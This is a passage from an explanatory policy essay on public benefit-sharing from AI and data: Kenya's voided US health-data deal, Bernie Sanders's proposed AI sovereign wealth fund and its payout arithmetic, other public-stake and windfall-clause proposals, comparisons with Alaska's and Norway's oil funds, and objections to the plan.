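Kenya was the first country to sign a health agreement, on 4 December 2025, in return for $1.6 billion over five years. It came with an agreement to share health data. The Consumer Federation of Kenya and a senator, Okiya Omtatah, went to court. Within weeks, one High Court judge had suspended the transfer of sensitive health data and another had suspended the whole programme, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch*.

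The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. The judges held that interrupting treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria could cause deaths, which no later ruling could reverse. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the government had warned that programmes serving about 1.4 million people were at risk. The consumer federation had also argued that the data transfer would be irreversible, because Kenyan courts could not recall the records or supervise their use once they were abroad (Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026)).

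On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi declared both agreements void. *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), published by the Kenyan legal rights group KELIN, reports that she found the government had breached the constitution's requirements of public participation, transparency and accountability. She also refused to delay the ruling for 30 days.

The judgment concerns how the government made the agreements, so Kenya could sign similar terms after consulting the public properly. A higher court could also still overturn the judgment. It cannot bring back any data that Kenya transferred between May and December.

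Kenya was in a much weaker position than Indonesia had been. The manufacturers needed Indonesia's virus and had nothing as urgent to withhold. The United States could withhold medicines that Kenyan patients take every day, so if Kenya had refused to share its data, it would have had to find the money for them elsewhere.

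## Should the public hold shares in AI companies?

Indonesia could bargain over its flu viruses because it still had samples to withhold. AI companies already have the web text that trained today's chatbots, so nobody can withhold it. Some politicians and AI companies have therefore proposed giving the public a share of the companies.

The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders published on 18 June 2026. It would put half the shares of every large American AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that spends or pays out its returns on the public's behalf. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, but the general idea has supporters in both parties and in the industry.

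### What the bill would take

The bill would impose an excise tax, which is a tax on a particular activity, on companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from any of these businesses:

- data centres that develop or run AI models at scale, and other large centres with very power-hungry equipment
- chips, computers and networking equipment for AI
- AI models that took at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train
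- robots that use AI to work with little or no human control

Companies would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury. Someone who owned 1% of the company would then own 0.5%. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, including the special shares that give some founders extra votes.

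A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business within 90 days and would pay the tax only on that part. The two parts could not share directors, run joint ventures or belong to the same parent company. Alphabet, for example, could not keep both YouTube and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

Sanders calls the tax "one-time", but it would apply again whenever a company issued shares, including shares for its staff. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells new shares to raise $10 billion. It must also give the fund the same number of shares for free. The company is now worth $110 billion. The new investors own $10 billion of it, the fund's stake has risen from $50 billion to $55 billion, and the earlier private owners' stake has fallen from $50 billion to $45 billion. AI developers raise money often, so this recurring charge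 could discourage investment more than the original one.

The bill's findings justify the tax on the grounds that the public should share in wealth that comes from a public resource. They say AI is such a resource because its value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations. They also say a few "oligarchs" took this work without permission or payment.

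This reasoning supports a claim against companies that train models, but the tax goes much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) counts Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay. Dell profits from training on people's writing by selling servers to the companies that do it, but power stations also profit by selling those companies electricity.

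The findings also give no reason for choosing half. In the earlier worked example, a united population got half of what a model earned after expenses, but the bill would take half of whole companies, including the buildings and machines that investors paid for.

### Who would cast the votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three. Five seats would require a particular background, such as labour, privacy or managing a public fund. Members would serve for five years, and could not own shares in AI companies or work for one for five years afterwards.

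The bill's summary describes the lists as bipartisan, but the majority leader and the Speaker often belong to the same party, and the minority's leaders would have no list. No more than four members could belong to one party, but if one party held the White House and both chambers, its leaders would still choose the other three. The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials in this way.

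The commission would vote the public's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when it hurt the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

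With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, and it could pass such a decision with the support of one other shareholder.

### What the payout comes to

The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay "more than $1,000 to everyone in America". The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million US residents. That payment would be yearly, not monthly as in Reason's headline.

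The payment is very sensitive to the assumptions behind it:

| Assumption | Total a year | Per US resident | If everyone in the world shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion fund, 5% payout | $350 billion | $1,030 | $43 |
| $7 trillion fund, 3% payout | $210 billion | $620 | $26 |
| Share values fall by a quarter, 5% payout | $263 billion | $770 | $32 |
| Share values fall by a quarter, 3% payout | $158 billion | $460 | $19 |
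| $7 trillion fund, companies pay dividends of 1% | $70 billion | $210 | $9 |

The last row may be the most realistic. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Large American companies pay annual dividends of only a little more than 1% of their share price. To pay out 5%, the fund would have to sell shares or press companies to invest less and pay much higher dividends.

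Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares. But the bill only bars payouts that require a sale, so the commission might be able to sell by choice. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

Congress would also have to approve the spending every year. Any money it spent on health care, education or housing, as the bill allows, would reduce the direct payments.

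If share values fell, the fund would bear half of the loss in the companies' value, and families who had come to rely on its payments would be hurt. Sanders's office says that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", which is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

### Smaller stakes and older ideas

President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in AI companies but has published no plan for them. In June 2026 he told reporters that pieces of the companies "could be given to the American public". In an interview with TIME that autumn, he ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies but, when asked about taking shares in them, said "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

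Trump's model is Intel, the chipmaker, in which the government holds about 10%. He said that stake had made the country about $60 billion. The government got the shares in 2025 for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised, and agreed not to take a seat on the board. Sanders's bill, by contrast, would give companies nothing for their shares. Trump also signed an order in February 2025 calling for a national wealth fund. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

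OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, though it describes its policy ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In July, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating the idea that each leading AI company should give the government 5% of its shares.

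The Fulcrum values a gift of 5% of OpenAI's shares at about $42.6 billion and estimates that similar gifts from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would bring the total to around $800 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would come to $40 billion, or about $120 per US resident. If only OpenAI gave shares, the payout would be about $6 each.

Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may see giving away a 5% stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government with that stake would have a reason to keep them in business, though the Sanders bill bans using its fund for bailouts.

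Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's position by listing it among the supporters of a wealth fund. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) included such funds among nine sets of ideas from outside experts, which Anthropic cautioned were not necessarily its own policies. The company's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out responses to three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, Anthropic proposes letting people hold AI shares in existing government-backed savings accounts, which can now hold only index funds. At about 10%, it would prioritize better unemployment insurance. It proposes "sovereign wealth models" and shared equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Stan reports that Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a government stake in the company.

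Britain has few such companies to tax, which is why the New Statesman argues that it "can't even begin" to have the American debate. A British fund would therefore probably have to buy its shares. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), Liam Byrne, a Labour MP and former Treasury minister, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help finance AI and give the public part of the gains. The Centre for British Progress has made a related proposal, described in Anthropic's 2025 post, for an "AI Bond" that would invest in AI and spread the returns across the country.

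Buying shares is a much weaker form of benefit-sharing than being given them, because the public would take the same risk for the same return as any other investor and get nothing extra for having supplied data. If Britain had bought 1% of OpenAI at a valuation of $900 billion, it would have paid $9 billion. If the company had then doubled in value, the gain would have been about $130 per British resident, before subtracting interest on any money the government borrowed to buy the shares. If the value had halved, taxpayers would have lost $4.5 billion.

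A data dividend would pay people directly for their data. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for one in 2019, but the state never passed a law to create it. The payments would have been small. Facebook made about $22 billion in profit in 2018 from 2.3 billion users, so paying out all of it would have given each user less than $10. A dividend would also have needed a way to decide whose data counted, a problem that equal payments from a fund avoid.

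Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a certain fraction of the world's economic output. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the idea in 2020. In one version, the company would give away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above that.

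If world output is $120 trillion, the clause would require a company with $200 billion in profit to give away $800 million. A company with $2 trillion in profit would give away about $171 billion, or $21 for everyone alive. The clause costs a company almost nothing unless it becomes richer than any company has ever been, which makes it easy to sign. The money would go to humanity as a whole, which fits the premise about collective knowledge better than any of the national funds do.

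But it relies on companies keeping their word. OpenAI made a related promise to cap what investors could earn and give anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit took a stake of about 26% instead. That stake may turn out to be worth more to the public than the cap would have been, but the company was able to renegotiate the promise before it had paid out anything.

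### Alaska's and Norway's oil money

Sanders's bill cites Alaska as a precedent. The state sold drilling rights for about $900 million in 1969 and spent most of the money within a few years. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. Politicians may spend the fund's earnings but not the money paid in. The fund now holds $91 billion and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, according to Fortune (2026).

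Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's payments. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, ruling that dividends have to compete with other spending every year. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026.

Alaska's fund is worth more than $120,000 per resident, so a 5% draw would come to about $6,000 each, but most of the draw pays for public services. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 per American, so the same draw would come to about $1,000 each. If Congress divided it as Alaska does, with roughly a fifth going to dividends, each person would receive about $200.

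Norway took a larger share of its oil. The state took direct stakes in oil fields and set up its own oil company, and it taxes oil companies' profits at 78%. Parliament created an oil fund in 1990, and the first deposit came in 1996. The fund is now worth more than £1.5 trillion, according to LabourList (2026). Governments aim to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they now put at 3%, and all the main parties have broadly accepted this guideline. The fund invests only abroad and may own no more than 10% of any listed company's voting shares, so it can earn money from thousands of companies without running them.

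Byrne's *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (2026) applies the lesson about saving to Britain, which also had North Sea oil but did not save the money. That lesson carries over to AI, though much of the comparison with oil does not hold.

The governments of Norway and Alaska owned their oil before anyone drilled for it. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, contrasts Norway's petroleum revenue with Sanders's plan to transfer private companies' shares. Cameron (2026) likewise argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries behind funds like Norway's. No government owned the text of the internet, but England's health records are more like oil in this respect, because the state holds them and can refuse access.

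Norway could tax oil profits at 78% because companies that wanted Norwegian oil had to drill there, while an AI developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

The oil funds also reduced risk, because they turned one volatile resource into shares and bonds from many industries. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies, so all its money could fall in value at once, as the NHS trusts' shares in Sensyne did. Alaska also bases its yearly draw on its fund's average value over five years, so if the fund lost a quarter of its value in one of those years, the average would fall by about 5%. Sanders's bill would average the value over a single year, so a fall of a quarter that lasted the whole year would cut the payout by a quarter.

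### Objections

Reason calls the plan an "outright seizure of property". The US constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but courts rarely apply this rule to taxes. But in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken property when it made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. Lawyers for the AI companies would surely argue that handing over shares is more like handing over raisins than paying tax. The government could answer that a company issuing new shares gives up nothing it already had, though its existing shareholders' stake would still be halved.

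Supporters would say that the companies took something first, by training their models on unpaid work. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which shares Sanders's aims but prefers a different plan, describes the companies' enormous valuations as a transfer of wealth. That is a reasonable answer to the founder of such a company, but a poor one to a retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares in Dell. Still, most of the cost would fall on wealthy people, because the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of all shares.

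American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that politicians would use the shares to advance their own agendas, and that companies would compete for the White House's favour instead of for customers. This could happen without Sanders's bill, since the Trump administration has already taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, by American Action Forum's count. Shares held by a commission that published its votes and could not easily be replaced might be an improvement on stakes that a president negotiates himself. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of these deals overlook their "civic dividends".

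A harder problem is that the bill gives the commission two purposes that can conflict. Reason points out that a company which acts against its own financial interests will struggle to support a wealth fund. But the cost to each citizen could be small. Suppose the commission blocked a product it thought dangerous, and the company lost $100 billion in value. The fund would lose $50 billion, which would reduce the 5% payout by $2.5 billion a year, or about $7 per person. Many people might consider that a fair price for safety. The commission would be much less likely to block a product if it had to do so often, or if Congress had already promised the money.

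The commission would also own half of each competing AI company. American Action Forum warns that directors with the same instructions at every company would tend to act alike, even though the bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors. The fund would have a financial incentive against price competition. If one AI company cut its prices and took customers from another, the fund would gain on one holding and lose on the other, and the lower prices would leave it worse off overall. The goal of fair competition is meant to counter this incentive, but it would be one of five goals.

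Investors could respond by putting their money elsewhere. A one-time tax imposed without warning would not change later decisions, because nobody could avoid it. This one would fall on every new share and on every new company that reached $200 million in AI sales. A start-up would owe nothing below that threshold and lose half its shares on reaching it, so founders would have a strong reason to stop growing, sell the company or start it abroad.

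The bill would treat a company that moved abroad as American if its old shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business remained in the United States. These rules would not cover a company founded in London or Singapore. The United States has skilled staff, chips and customers that are hard to find elsewhere, so a modest tax would probably drive few companies away, but the bill would take half of a company.

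DeHaven objects that the government cannot stay neutral towards companies it owns when it "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". If a new safety rule reduced AI share prices by a tenth, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person, and voters might blame the rule. Governments already take a share of company profits through tax, at 21% for the main US corporate tax, and still regulate the companies. But people rarely know how much of the government's income comes from a particular industry, whereas they would know that their yearly cheque came from AI companies. The concern is stronger for a 5% gift, because the companies would choose to make it and would know what they hoped to get in return.

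People outside the United States would get nothing from the American plans, although the bill's premise refers to humanity. If Americans had written a third of the training text, the other two-thirds of the payout, about $233 billion a year, would belong to people abroad. Dividing the whole payout equally would give everyone in the world $43, which is trivial to most Americans but several weeks' income to someone in extreme poverty. Other governments could tax AI companies' sales in their own countries. This would raise money in large markets but very little in the poorest countries, where people buy few AI services.

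In a July 2026 poll, 69% of respondents supported a public stake in AI companies. A free share of a rich industry attracts that much support more easily than a particular bill does. The result might have been different if the question had mentioned pension savings or the possibility of no payment in a bad year. Alaskans have kept their oil fund through fifty years of rising and falling oil prices, which is much better evidence of public acceptance than any poll about a hypothetical fund.

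### Would ordinary taxation do the same?

A government can tax a profitable industry without a theory about data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity", and suggests taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Taxes reach people who gain from AI without owning an AI company, bring in cash instead of shares that someone has to value, and can rise or fall as circumstances change. Norway raised much of its oil money through taxes.

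The $350 billion payout Sanders promises would still be hard to raise. It equals about three-quarters of what the US government collected in corporate income tax in 2025. An AI company that makes no profit pays no corporate tax and usually no dividends, so the fund could get cash from it only by selling shares.

Shares have two advantages over a profits tax. Their value can rise long before a company makes a profit, so a fund that was free to sell them could benefit from growth that the tax would miss. They also come with votes, which is a reason to prefer them if the main goal is public control of AI. But the government can ban a dangerous product without owning half the company that makes it.

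The use of the public's data adds less to the case for public shares than the bill's supporters suggest. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argues for broad ownership because, as machines do more of the work, wealth will go to those who "own the robots". This is close to James Meade's argument, so it would justify a stake in Dell or Tesla as easily as one in OpenAI. Anthropic likewise ties funds that would hold such stakes to job losses rather than to data.

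A claim based on data does not depend on unemployment, because people supplied the data whether or not they later lose their jobs. But it supports charging only companies that train models, in proportion to what the data contributed, and the money would be owed to people in every country. Using it to justify the American fund would require further reasons for charging Dell and for not paying Kenyans.

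The case for public shareholding is strongest where a public body still controls the data. A health service could ask for shares as part of the price of letting a company train on its records. This would require no new tax, and it would not be a seizure of property because the company could refuse. A national fund like Norway's could hold the shares alongside other investments, and could give up its votes in return for a larger stake or a veto over particular uses. Governments cannot sell access to text that companies have already copied. For that text, a tax on profits or sales would raise money with fewer conflicts of interest than owning half the industry.
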